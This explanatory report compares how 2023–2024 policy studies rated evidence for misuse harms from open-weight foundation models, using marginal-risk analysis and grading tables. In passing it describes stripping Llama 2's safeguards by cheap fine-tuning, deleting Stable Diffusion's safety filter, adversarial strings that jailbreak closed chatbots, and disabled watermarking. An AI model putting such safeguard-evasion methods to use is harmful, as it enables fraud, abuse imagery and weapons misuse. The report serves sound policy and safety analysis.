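# How reports of 2023–2024 rated the evidence for different harms from open foundation models

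## What the reports compared, and what "marginal risk" means

A foundation model is a large AI model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. Examples include GPT-4, which writes text, and Stable Diffusion, which makes images from written descriptions. Some developers let outsiders use a model only through a website or programming interface that the developer controls, while others release the model itself for anyone to download. In 2023 and 2024, several research institutes tried to work out how much harm people could do with downloadable models that they could not do otherwise. Their conclusions are hard to compare, partly because the evidence was thin and partly because the institutes compared open release with different things.

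### Weights, and what changes when a developer releases them

People who download an open model get its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. They don't have to pay for the training, which costs far more than running the model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest version of Llama 2, its language model of July 2023. Running that model took two rented chips at about $2 an hour each.

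Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion were the usual examples in this debate, and they show why release matters for misuse. Stable Diffusion came with a filter against unsafe images, but the filter was a separate step in the code that runs the model, and Seger and colleagues point out that a user could remove it by deleting one line. Meta built the safeguards in the chat version of Llama 2 into the model itself by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour. More fine-tuning could remove them. Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, cites researchers who did this to a mid-sized Llama 2 for less than $200.

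A company that runs its own model can also monitor and restrict its use by logging requests, limiting their number and closing accounts. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) note in *The Use of Open Models in Research* that once users run the weights on their own machines, no outside organisation can limit or oversee what they do. Some oversight remains possible when people rent an open model from a hosting company, since the host knows which model it is serving.

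Release is also permanent, because a developer can stop further downloads but cannot recall existing copies. It also cannot count on users to install a safer version, because safety updates often remove a capability, and people who want that capability have a reason to keep the old version. Even a restricted release can become public. Meta offered the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked onto the internet about a week after it began taking requests.

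The reports define "open" differently. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call a model open if its weights are widely available, and closed otherwise. The developer may keep the training data and code private, and may restrict who uses the model and for what. Llama 2 is open by this definition even though its licence excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users, a condition that disqualifies it as open-source software in the traditional sense. Seger and colleagues use "open-source" for nearly the same set of models, those with public weights and architecture. Brammer prefers a scale of seven levels of access and reserves "fully open" for the top one, where the public can download every component.

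### Risk compared with what?

Someone who runs a fraud with Llama 2 might have run it with GPT-4, or with no model at all. Counting frauds that involve Llama 2 therefore does not show what its release did. Kapoor and colleagues, along with several of the same authors in an earlier policy brief, put the weight on marginal risk, the risk that open release adds:

*marginal risk = risk with open release − risk under the baseline*

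The baseline is whatever open release is compared with. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) names two baselines: closed models, and older technology such as search engines. The choice of baseline can determine whether open release appears to add risk.

Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain fraud, and 100 of them succeed using web search alone, while 160 would succeed using an open model. The marginal risk of open release compared with web search is 60 frauds a year. Suppose instead that nobody had released the open model, and the same people turned to an equally capable closed model whose safeguards stop one user in twenty. The 950 who get past the safeguards succeed at the open-model rate of 16 per cent, which makes 152 frauds. The other 50 use web search, and 5 of them succeed. The total is 157 frauds, so the marginal risk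 of open release compared with this closed model is 3 frauds a year.

The harm is the same in both comparisons. What moved the figure from 60 to 3 was the quality of the closed model's safeguards. If *s* is the share of users they stop, then

*R(closed) = (1 − s) × R(open) + s × R(search)*

and therefore

*R(open) − R(closed) = s × [R(open) − R(search)]*.

If the closed model's safeguards stopped nine users in ten, the open model's marginal risk relative to it would be 54. This assumes that the two models are equally capable. The open model's marginal risk could be negative if the closed model were much better at fraud and its safeguards often failed.

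Much of the disagreement over closed-model baselines is in effect about *s*, which differs from harm to harm. Bommasani and colleagues write that the safeguards of closed models could not withstand deliberate attacks, which suggests a low value. They judge those safeguards relatively more effective at preventing sexual imagery. They are unsure about voice cloning, but note that a company can ask for a credit card and trace a recording back to the account that made it, which may deter some people.

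Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used the weights of open models, including Llama 2, to generate strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The same strings also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Seger and colleagues do not work out how this affects estimates of marginal risk. If open release weakens the safeguards of closed models, then a comparison with current closed models will understate the risk that open release added, because the baseline already includes some of the damage. The fairer comparison is with closed models in a world without open ones, which nobody can observe.

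Kapoor and colleagues allow other baselines, including hypothetical ones, as long as analysts state which one they are using. They use biological risk to show how omitting the baseline can mislead. Open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the public internet, so the finding provides little evidence of added risk compared with web search.

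### The harms

Kapoor and colleagues found seven kinds of misuse, or "harm categories", in the literature on open models.

- Biological weapons: a model helps someone obtain, make or spread a dangerous pathogen.
- Cyberattacks: a model helps someone find flaws in software, write malicious code or break into computer systems.
- Spear-phishing: a fraudster uses a model to write deceptive messages tailored to a particular person.
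- Voice-cloning scams: a fraudster imitates the voice of a relative, friend or colleague, sometimes from a few seconds of recorded speech, and asks for money.
- Disinformation: someone uses a model to produce false or misleading material, often for an influence operation, which is an organised and covert effort to sway public opinion.
- Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII): someone makes or shares sexual images of a person without that person's consent.
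- Child sexual abuse material (CSAM): someone makes sexual images of children, whether by altering photographs of real children or by generating new pictures.

The seven harms involve different kinds of models. Language models matter most for biological weapons, cyberattacks, spear-phishing and disinformation. The two kinds of sexual imagery depend on image generators, which are much cheaper to train and often small enough to run on a laptop or phone. A single verdict on all "open models" ignores that difference.

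### The reports in order

GovAI's report came first, on 29 September 2023. In this policy analysis, Seger and colleagues weigh the risks and benefits of open release, look for other ways to get the benefits, and argue that some near-future models will be too dangerous to release openly at first. A month later, the US executive order on AI called for a report to the president comparing the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, later collected public comments for that report (NTIA, 2024).

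Two reports appeared on 13 December 2023. In a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), Bommasani and colleagues review the evidence for each harm in about a paragraph and warn legislators that several proposed rules would burden open developers most. Brammer wrote the other report for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, to establish how risk changes as access widens. Brammer drew on six months of interviews, a survey and closed working-group meetings, and relied on the working group's collective judgement where published research was lacking.

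In January 2024, RAND, a US policy research organisation, published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), which reports an experiment in which teams played attackers planning a biological attack. All the teams had internet access, and some also had a chatbot. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, points out that the study tested planning, which is narrower than the risk of an attack. RAND did not identify the chatbots, and the experiment compared language models with web search, so it is only indirect evidence about open release.

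Kapoor and colleagues followed on 27 February 2024 with a position paper in which they grade earlier studies of the seven harms on six questions. The machine-learning conference ICML later selected it for an oral presentation. While the report to the president was still pending, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a post explaining what might happen if the United States left open models unregulated, from the viewpoints of people with five different priorities. *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), the last item, is a three-page article in *Science* of 11 October 2024 that presents the brief's argument about regulation to scientific readers.

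Some of the reports on that list share authors, so their judgements are not all independent. The same ten people wrote the *Science* article and the HAI brief, and nine of them also co-wrote the paper by Kapoor and colleagues. On the other side, three of GovAI's authors, including Elizabeth Seger, contributed to the IST report, which takes its definition of a foundation model from GovAI.

| Work | Compares open release with | Harms it treats |
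|---|---|---|
| Seger and colleagues (GovAI) | Access through a developer's interface | Influence operations, surveillance, scams and spear-phishing, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Bommasani and colleagues (HAI brief) | Closed models; older technology | All seven, with NCII and CSAM in one entry |
| Brammer (IST) | Lower levels of access | One category, "malicious use" |
| Mouton and colleagues (RAND) | No direct comparison; sets chatbots against the internet alone | Planning of biological attacks |
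| Kapoor and colleagues | Closed models, older technology or another stated baseline | All seven, separately |
| CSET | Closed models, in passing | Scams, disinformation, deepfake sexual imagery, support for cyberattacks |

### Severity, likelihood and evidence

A high rating in one of these works and a low rating in another need not conflict, because the authors were often rating different things. Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. Likelihood is how probable or frequent it is. Risk, in the formula above, combines the two. An evidence rating is a judgement of how well anyone has shown that open release makes a difference, and it can be low even when the difference is large, if nobody has measured it.

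Biological weapons and NCII differ in both the scale of the potential harm and the strength of the evidence. A released pathogen could kill a great many people, but in early 2024 the case that open models make such an attack more likely was mostly conjecture. Fake sexual images harm one person at a time, and there were already documented incidents of people using open models to make them.

GovAI's central term, "extreme risk", classifies harms by severity and covers significant physical harm and disruption to key functions of society. Seger and colleagues treat likelihood separately, and concede that the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough for the worst cases. Brammer's scale is harder to interpret. It has five steps from low to high, with no separate mark for the strength of the evidence, and Brammer adds that where there are unknowns, "risk is amplified". Readers therefore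 cannot tell whether the working group rated a risk "high" because it had seen a lot of harm or because it had very little evidence.

In the HAI brief, Bommasani and colleagues call the evidence of marginal risk "quite limited" and say this does not mean open models pose no risk. But readers can easily take the phrase to mean that the risk is small, particularly because the brief goes on to warn against regulating. CSET was more guarded and described many effects of open models as ambiguous or difficult to quantify.

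## Reports that argued from capability and severity: GovAI, IST and CSET

GovAI, IST and CSET argued from what foundation models could do, or might soon do, and from how bad the consequences would be. They ran no experiments for these reports and counted no incidents. Seger and colleagues cited the most evidence, and only Brammer published ratings.

### The evidence behind GovAI's list

Seger and colleagues list five kinds of malicious use. They add in a footnote that open release is not to blame for the misuse of AI as such, because people can also misuse a model through a developer's interface if its restrictions fail. They worry that open release spreads dangerous capabilities to more people and lowers the barriers to using them. The list therefore covers what people might do with AI in general, and most of its evidence would hold even if no developer had released any weights.

 

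The evidence Seger and colleagues cite on influence operations is mostly conjecture. Six of the seven works theorise about automated propaganda, interactive deepfakes of politicians or fabricated histories. The seventh is a news article about CounterCloud, an automated system that runs on a language model. CounterCloud picked out political articles, wrote and published replies to them, and drew readers with tweets and the profiles of invented journalists. This showed that one system could carry out all the steps. Seger and colleagues call it an experiment, but mention no comparison group or figure for how many people read or believed the output.

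The report cites observations that AI surveillance tools have spread to both autocracies and democracies. The two surveys behind that claim date from 2019, before Llama or Stable Diffusion existed. The tools are largely face recognition, voice recognition and predictive policing, which governments were using without foundation models. The report considers authoritarian governments the most likely abusers, but does not show that they need downloadable models.

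The entry on scams and spear-phishing has the most varied support:

- a demonstration, by a co-author of the GovAI report, that language models can write convincing tailored messages at negligible cost;
- a security company's report that malicious chatbots and "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) were spreading on criminal forums;
- an incident in which thieves cloned an executive's voice and stole $35 million from a Japanese firm.

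The news article about the theft appeared in October 2021, also before Stable Diffusion and Llama were released. It is good evidence that voice-cloning fraud happens, but it cannot show what effect releasing those models had.

For cyberattacks, Seger and colleagues cite an early demonstration in which researchers used a chatbot to develop malware. They also mention "some evidence", from work published between 2018 and 2022, that AI-generated malware can evade detection. For attacks on electrical grids, they cite a 2017 paper about malware for industrial controllers, which long predates the models at issue. It is conjecture that a chatbot that helps with code would enable an attacker to shut down a grid. Kapoor and colleagues later graded this discussion in their review.

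The most serious evidence concerns biological and chemical weapons, and much of it comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Before GPT-4's release, testers found that it could re-engineer known harmful compounds. One tester used it to generate the formula of a new, unpatented molecule and order the substance to their house, though the authors do not say that the molecule was dangerous. They also cite ChemCrow, which connects a language model to 17 chemistry tools, and researchers who repurposed drug-discovery software to design toxic molecules. The authors otherwise exclude specialised tools like that software from their scope.

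The most relevant item is a report from Anthropic on tests of its model Claude. Anthropic concluded that a language model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with internet access alone, and could make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. It called the effects "likely small today" and expected them to become real within two to three years. Of the evidence listed, this is the closest to evidence of marginal risk, because Anthropic named a baseline. But Seger and colleagues report no measurements from the tests, and Claude was a closed model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) traces some of policymakers' attention to the subject to a flurry of media reports that often featured the heads of think tanks and AI companies.

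The list omits CSAM. The report mentions it only once, several pages earlier, as a passing example of how people already misuse foundation models, alongside fake interviews with politicians and phone scams. The source, a *Guardian* article from September 2023 whose headline attributes the material to "open source AI", is one of the few pieces of evidence in the report that directly concern open models.

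NCII has no entry either. The closest the paper comes is a remark about people who keep an old image generator to make nude art. The omission probably follows from the paper's focus on extreme risk, since fake sexual images harm individuals rather than key functions of society.

### The argument from extreme risk

Seger and colleagues do not need the list to prove that open models are already causing severe harm. Their conclusion rests on four premises:

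1. Some models of the near future may be capable enough to enable extreme harm.
2. Once a developer releases the weights, users can remove safeguards and add dangerous capabilities, and the developer cannot undo the release.
3. Releasing such models probably helps attackers more than defenders.
4. Developers can get many of the benefits of openness in safer ways, for example by giving vetted researchers special access.

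If all four hold, developers should withhold some models, at least at first.

"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" illustrates "extreme" risk with an earlier paper's figures of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It concedes that the models of 2023 "arguably" fell short of this, but is less clear about later ones. The abstract describes models that may pose such risks as "likely to be developed in the near future", and the main text calls it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough. A footnote, however, disclaims any prediction about how risky the next generation will be and limits the paper's claim to saying that developers should assess the risks and be willing to hold a model back.

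These statements are compatible if the argument is about precaution, since a developer can have good reason to test for a danger without predicting that the test will find it. The report notes that capabilities have often emerged unexpectedly, and that developers have sometimes discovered them only after release. It adds that an attacker may need very little computing power, since a few runs of a model could find one critical flaw in a piece of infrastructure.

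Their figures on cost complicate the case for withholding weights. Training GPT-3, the most powerful language model available in June 2020, cost at least $4.6 million by one estimate. By September 2022, a developer could in theory train an equally powerful model for $450,000. If costs keep falling at that rate, withholding a model delays its spread but may not prevent it. Seger and colleagues partly allow for this, since they expect some models will become safe to release once society has better defences.

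### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

The premise about attackers and defenders draws on a 2020 paper by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who asked when publishing knowledge does more for people who want to misuse a technology than for people who want to prevent misuse. As Seger and colleagues set it out, the answer depends on five factors:

- **Counterfactual possession:** whether attackers or defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway. If so, publication changes little.
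- **Absorption and application capacity:** whether they can understand the knowledge and put it to use.
- **Resources for solution finding:** how many more people will work on defences once the knowledge is public.
- **Availability of effective solutions:** whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to develop.
- **Difficulty or cost of propagating solutions:** how easily a fix reaches everyone who needs it.

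For ordinary software, the factors often favour defenders. If a researcher publishes a flaw in a web browser, attackers gain little, because they could probably have found it themselves. The browser's developer writes a patch that closes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. But if a developer releases a language model that turns out to be very good at writing fraudulent emails, a safer version does not help the victims, because the fraudster keeps the old one. Banks, email providers and the recipients themselves have to defend against the emails.

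Seger and colleagues give four reasons why fixes for AI tend to be imperfect. Researchers don't understand how advanced models work internally well enough to locate the source of a failure. Models learn some faults, such as bias, from training data that nobody can clean completely. Preventing misuse may require changes to society as well as to the technology. Finally, some weaknesses are hard to fix quickly. For example, a model's outputs are partly random, and it cannot reliably distinguish malicious instructions hidden in its input from legitimate ones.

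Bias and hidden instructions can hurt people who use a model in good faith, but they don't bear on malicious use, because someone planning a cyberattack does not depend on them. The reason that best fits the harms in GovAI's list is the need for changes to society, and that need must differ from case to case. Email filters already exist, while defences against a new pathogen could take much longer to build.

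Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative and say that the balance between attackers and defenders will vary with the model, its use and the components released. In general, they maintain only that open release favours attackers more in AI than in software. That could be true even if releasing AI models helped defenders on balance, as long as it helped them less than releasing software does. The claim also doesn't specify the size of the effect for each harm. Counterfactual possession, meaning what attackers would have had without the release, is close to the question behind marginal risk, but Seger and colleagues do not work through it for the five kinds of misuse.

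### IST's matrix

Brammer drew on the same paper by Shevlane and Dafoe to argue that a technical publication most helps people who are capable enough to apply it but could not have discovered its contents alone. The IST report builds on this interest in access with a matrix of six risk categories and seven levels of access.

At level 0, nobody outside the developer can use the model. At level 1, the developer publishes a paper about it. At level 2, outsiders can send requests through an interface, and at level 3, they get more information about how the model works. At level 4, people can download the model after registering or applying. At level 5, anyone can download it, though the developer may withhold some components. At level 6, every component is public.

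| Risk | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom: developers cut corners to keep up | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Malicious use | Low | Low | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Capability overhang: the model has abilities its developer did not foresee | Low | Low-medium | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
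| Compliance failure: rules and safeguards stop working | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Human out of the loop: the model acts without human checks | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Reinforcing bias | Medium-high | Low | High | Medium-high | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The working group reached its ratings through many rounds of debate, drawing on a survey sent to people at AI companies, think tanks, governments and universities. Brammer names fifteen contributors and says others chose to stay anonymous. The report does not give the survey questions, the number of responses or the extent of disagreement, so readers cannot trace a rating back to the answers behind it.

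Brammer promises to point out where conclusions rest on the group's judgement, and does so for capability overhang and for taking the human out of the loop. The part on malicious use has no such note, although the only experiment in it is the cheap removal of Llama 2's safeguards.

The explanation for the malicious-use row is almost entirely about the effort an attacker would need. Risk is low at levels 0 and 1 because an attacker would need great resources to build or reverse-engineer a model. It rises at level 2, where users can try to jailbreak the model, and again at level 3, where they learn more about it. Once they can download it, they need less money and skill to adapt it. The row plausibly ranks how much opportunity each level gives an attacker, but it does not estimate how many people would take the opportunity, how often they would succeed or what damage they would do.

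The evidence for the last step, from medium-high to high, is particularly thin. Brammer cites the Llama 2 experiment at level 6, but the report's examples of fully open models are BLOOM and Mistral 7B. The experiment required Llama 2's weights, which are also available at lower levels of access. The result supports a difference in risk between using a model through an interface and downloading it, but it does not show that publishing the remaining components makes misuse easier.

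### What one row for malicious use leaves out

Brammer lists five kinds of harm in the malicious-use row: fraud and other crime, disinformation, human rights abuses by authoritarian states, disruption of critical infrastructure, and conflict between states. The supporting references are uneven. The source for fraud is a paper about language models that deceive their own users, which is a different problem from criminals using a model to deceive other people. The source for attacks on infrastructure is a British government report about future risks.

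A single row is also accurate only if access affects all these harms in the same way, which there are good reasons to doubt. A fraudulent email can look like ordinary business correspondence, so a closed model may write it without any jailbreak, and downloading an open model would then add little. A government that wants to monitor dissidents may be able to build its own system, in which case public access matters less. Attacks on a power grid may be limited mainly by what the best models can do. If one harm rises steeply with access and another hardly changes, a shared rating of medium-high is inaccurate for both.

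Neither the matrix nor the rest of the report mentions biological weapons or NCII. Brammer mentions sexual abuse material only as an example of output that safeguards are meant to block and that users may try to obtain by jailbreaking. The closing pages refer to deepfakes and to "extreme and catastrophic cases" without connecting them to NCII or biological weapons. IST's "high" is therefore not a rating of the risk that open models contribute to a biological attack.

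### How CSET presented the two sides

CSET opens its post with four quotations, two in favour of open models and two warning about them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, says that closed systems which control what people read and see are a greater danger than any imagined catastrophe from open ones. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, says that lobbyists for large companies are exaggerating the dangers to obtain licensing rules that would hold back their open competitors. The two warnings are the central claim of the GovAI report and a statement by David Evan Harris that "unsecured AI" poses an enormous risk that nobody can yet contain. Harris and some of the GovAI report's contributors also contributed to the IST report, so the warnings in these publications came from a fairly small group of people.

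CSET then calls the division into two camps an oversimplification. It instead asks what matters to people who prioritize research and innovation, national security, oversight, safety, or a balanced distribution of power in the industry. For each priority, it lists benefits, risks and ambiguous effects. It places misuse under safety and names disinformation, scams, nonconsensual deepfake imagery, and support for cyber operations through spear-phishing, reconnaissance and social engineering. The list omits biological weapons and CSAM.

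None of these harms gets a rating. CSET warns readers not to infer from the number of points in a list that the risks outweigh the benefits, or the reverse. It marks effects that also apply to closed models to a significant degree, but it does not mark malicious use this way. CSET explains that the developers of closed models have more means to detect and disrupt such use. It evidently thinks that open release makes misuse worse, but it does not say by how much. It notes that a wider range of users and uses creates more opportunities for both legitimate use and misuse, and it calls the overall implications unclear.

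CSET also called the balance between offence and defence unclear, whereas GovAI had leaned towards the view that offence has the advantage. Both acknowledged that flaws in AI can be harder to patch than flaws in software. They disagreed more openly about future capabilities. CSET considered only the models of the time and advised policymakers not to give too much weight to hypothetical risks from capabilities that did not yet exist. GovAI's case depends on the need to prepare for such capabilities before they arrive. CSET recognised that the two positions are compatible, since someone could support releasing current models but oppose releasing later ones. It also cautioned against assuming that open models would always lag far behind closed ones.

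### CSET on biological risk

CSET had covered biological weapons separately in late 2023, in Batalis's *AI and Biorisk*. The paper compared what people could do with and without AI and did not discuss open weights. It distinguished users with little scientific knowledge from trained scientists, and chatbots from biological design tools, which are specialised programs that predict or design molecules and other biological systems.

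Batalis argues that both novices and experts can cause biological harm without AI. Beginners can learn the relevant concepts from school biology courses, online videos, vocational training or a synthetic-biology competition that has had more than 75,000 participants. But producing a biological agent is a long process that also requires laboratory experience, which not all of these sources provide.

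A chatbot could save a novice time by explaining technical terms and gathering scattered information. But Batalis found it unclear whether chatbots offered any advantage over an internet search, or how large it was. The explainer cites a 2023 study in which chatbots identified potential pandemic pathogens and ways of acquiring them. In the GovAI report, Seger and colleagues cite the same study to support their concern that foundation models may reduce the expertise needed for dangerous research. The two readings are compatible because Seger and colleagues asked what models might make possible, while Batalis asked what they added to existing sources.

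Experts need a chatbot less, since it might speed up their routine work without changing what they can do. Biological design tools could help them more, especially to design new or modified pathogens. Novices were unlikely to use those tools successfully in 2023, because the tools required scientific knowledge and programming skill. Batalis expected this to change if chatbots could operate the tools for them, but judged such systems not yet mature enough.

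The explainer also suggests that people who had assumed biological weapons were beyond them might try to make them because they believe a chatbot has lowered the barrier, even if it has not. Tests of a model's abilities would miss this effect. Batalis gives no overall rating of the risk and limits the analysis to the tools of autumn 2023. A later brief, *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis 2024), repeats that pathogens and toxins can cause harm without AI and calls for policies that work whatever the source of the threat.

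### Coverage by harm

The table shows which of the seven harms each organisation covered and what kind of evidence it cited.

| Harm | Seger and colleagues (GovAI) | Brammer (IST) | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Listed; red-team reports, demonstrations, conjecture | Not mentioned | Not in the post; the explainer by Batalis reviews existing knowledge |
| Cyberattacks | Listed; demonstrations, conjecture about infrastructure | Within malicious use; report on future risks | Listed; no evidence weighed |
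| Spear-phishing | Listed; demonstration, reports from criminal forums | Not named; fraud by "social engineering" is within malicious use | Listed; no evidence weighed |
| Voice-cloning scams | Within scams; incident | Not named; fraud is within malicious use | Not named; scams listed |
| Disinformation | Listed as influence operations; demonstration, conjecture | Within malicious use; earlier literature | Listed; no evidence weighed |
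| NCII | Not listed | Not mentioned | Listed; no evidence weighed |
| CSAM | Outside the list, as a passing example; news report | Only as output that safeguards block | Not listed |
| **Rating** | None for any harm | One for all malicious use: low-medium or medium through an interface, medium-high for downloadable models, high for fully open ones | None for any harm |

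## The Stanford–Princeton review: seven harms graded on six questions

GovAI, IST and CSET described people's worries about open models without systematically checking how good the evidence was for each one. Kapoor and colleagues checked it by picking one earlier study for each of the seven harms and assessing how much of the case for marginal risk it made. They found the case incomplete in every study except the one on CSAM.

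### The six questions

Kapoor and colleagues based their questions on threat modelling, a method that computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system, by what route, and what already protects it. A complete analysis of a harm answers all six:

1. Threat: what exactly would someone do with the model, and who would do it? A lone hacker and a state agency have different methods and resources.
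2. Existing risk: how much of this harm do people already suffer without open models?
3. Existing defences: what protects people now? Spam filters are a technical defence, and laws against distributing CSAM are a legal one.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: what do open models add, given the existing risk and defences?
5. Ease of new defence: how easily could people strengthen the old defences or build new ones, perhaps using open models themselves?
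6. Uncertainty and assumptions: what does the analysis take for granted, and what might change its conclusion?

The questions about existing risk and existing defences establish the baseline. The question about new defences matters because they may keep an increase in risk from lasting.

Suppose a criminal sends 10,000 fraudulent emails a month and filters stop 99 per cent of them, so 100 arrive. With an open model, the criminal sends 20,000 and 200 arrive. A study that counts only the emails sent would report an increase of 10,000, although only 100 more arrive. If the email provider then improves its filter to stop 99.5 per cent, the number arriving falls back to 100. A researcher who skipped the questions about defences would miss both how small the increase was and that the better filter removed it.

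Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework does not weigh the risks of release against the benefits, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether a developer should release a model. It also covers only risks that somebody has already thought of. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024), which discusses the framework in connection with web search, adds that it defines the steps of an assessment but sets no exact criteria. Two careful graders could therefore disagree about whether a few sentences on a topic count as a partial answer or none.

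### The 42 grades

The seven studies differ greatly in kind. For spear-phishing, the reviewers chose Hazell's 2023 demonstration of tailored emails written by language models, which GovAI's report also cites. For disinformation, they chose Musser's 2023 estimate of how much language models cut the cost of producing propaganda. In the biosecurity study, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), participants asked a language model how to obtain a dangerous virus. The NCII study (Lakatos, 2023) traces the growth of online services that "undress" people in photographs, and the CSAM study (Thiel and colleagues, 2023) examines computer-generated material on forums.

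The remaining two works are broader. The reviewers used GovAI's report by Seger and colleagues for cyberattacks. They used Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, for voice cloning, though it is about how researchers should publish work on artificial images, audio and text.

Kapoor and colleagues graded each study's answer to each question as clear, partial or absent. They did not add up the grades. The totals in the last column were calculated for this report, counting 1 for clear, 0.5 for partial and 0 for absent.

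| Harm (study) | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Evidence of marginal risk | Ease of new defence | Uncertainty and assumptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM (Thiel and colleagues) | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear | 6 |
| Voice-cloning scams (Ovadya and Whittlestone) | Clear | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Clear | 4 |
| Disinformation (Musser) | Clear | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Clear | 3 |
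| NCII (Lakatos) | Clear | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent | 2.5 |
| Spear-phishing (Hazell) | Clear | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Absent | 2 |
| Cyberattacks (Seger and colleagues) | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial | Absent | 1.5 |
| Biological weapons (Gopal and colleagues) | Clear | Absent | Partial | Absent | Absent | Absent | 1.5 |

Of the 42 grades, 13 are clear, 15 partial and 14 absent. Outside the CSAM row, every clear grade is for describing the threat or stating assumptions, and none is for existing risk, existing defences, marginal risk or the ease of new defence.

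The harms rank differently by total grade than by evidence of marginal risk alone. On marginal risk, CSAM comes first, NCII and voice cloning tie for second, and the other four tie for last. In the totals, disinformation moves ahead of NCII. The studies of these two harms, Musser on disinformation and Lakatos on NCII, received the same grades on four of the six questions. Lakatos offered some evidence of marginal risk and Musser offered none, but Musser stated the assumptions clearly and Lakatos did not state them at all, and that difference counted for more in the total.

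The total therefore measures how thoroughly a study covers the six questions. In principle, a study could score 5 out of 6 without any evidence that open models make a difference. The single column for that evidence is more informative about whether open release adds risk.

The value of a partial grade hardly affects the order. If a partial grade is worth *p*, cyberattacks score 3*p* and biological weapons score 1 + *p*. Cyberattacks therefore rank last when *p* is below 0.5, biological weapons rank last when it is above 0.5, and the two tie at 0.5. The rest of the order stays the same for any *p* between 0 and 1.

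### Why the biosecurity study scored low

Kapoor and colleagues gave the paper by Gopal and colleagues a clear grade for identifying the threat that people without training might obtain or create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. But they found no analysis of how such people might attempt an attack without a language model, so they graded the paper's analysis of existing risk as absent.

The study did somewhat better on existing defences, where it received a partial grade. It mentions obstacles such as the limited number of researchers who can assemble an influenza virus and populations' existing immunity to historical strains. It does not mention controls on buying raw materials or on benchtop DNA synthesisers (laboratory machines that make DNA), and it does not examine how well any defence works.

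On marginal risk, the reviewers objected that Gopal and colleagues did not compare the model's help with information already on the internet. Gopal and colleagues also relied on the safeguards of closed models without examining how users get around them by jailbreaking or fine-tuning. The reviewers graded ease of defence as absent because the paper gave no evidence that its proposed remedies, including legal liability and insurance, would work, especially against well-resourced attackers.

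The study's last absent grade was for assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues wanted an analysis of how models' abilities would develop, whether existing models could already help someone cause a new kind of pandemic, and how much an attacker could learn online anyway. In a blog post about their review, they call the study "a cautionary tale" and point out that it recommended avoiding the spread of model weights without comparing the models with the internet. Later experiments by RAND and OpenAI made that comparison and found no significant advantage for participants with a language model.

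The grade for marginal risk may look harsh, since Gopal and colleagues did compare two versions of Llama 2, one with its safeguards and one without. They used the first to stand for a future model whose safeguards work reliably. In the notation introduced earlier, they assumed that *s*, the share of users whom a closed model's safeguards stop, is close to 1. But when *s* is 1, the formula becomes

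*R(open) − R(closed) = R(open) − R(search)*.

Even on that assumption, the marginal risk depends on how well people would do with web search alone. Participants could search the web, but no group was limited to it. The lack of such a group matters more because Gopal and colleagues say that online resources and scientific publications contain enough information to map several feasible routes to the virus. The missing grade is fair if "marginal risk" means an increase over what people can already do. The comparison does show how much safeguards affect whether a model answers.

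The grade of "absent" for uncertainty is more debatable. Gopal and colleagues say that they are extrapolating from current models to more capable ones, and that they use openly malicious questions to imitate a future model with reliable safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues objected that these assumptions are not tested, but another reader might have given a "partial" for stating them.

### Why the CSAM study scored high

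Thiel and colleagues identified the material, as well as the hobbyist groups and forums for sharing CSAM that were involved. They found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 per cent of the CSAM on the forums they analysed. They also described existing defences, including laws and the databases of digital fingerprints that platforms use to recognise known images.

On marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues list four concerns that the study raises:

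- Someone can train a model on pictures of an abused child and make new images, which victimises the child again.
- People caught with real CSAM can claim that a computer generated it.
- Moderators have to look through increasingly realistic generated images to find those that show real children.
- A surge of generated material adds to the work of enforcement agencies.

The study links these concerns specifically to open release. Most of the generated material came from Stable Diffusion models. Open weights also make it hard to monitor how people use a model or to keep a watermark (a hidden mark that identifies an image as generated) in its output. Users had already disabled Stable Diffusion's watermarking.

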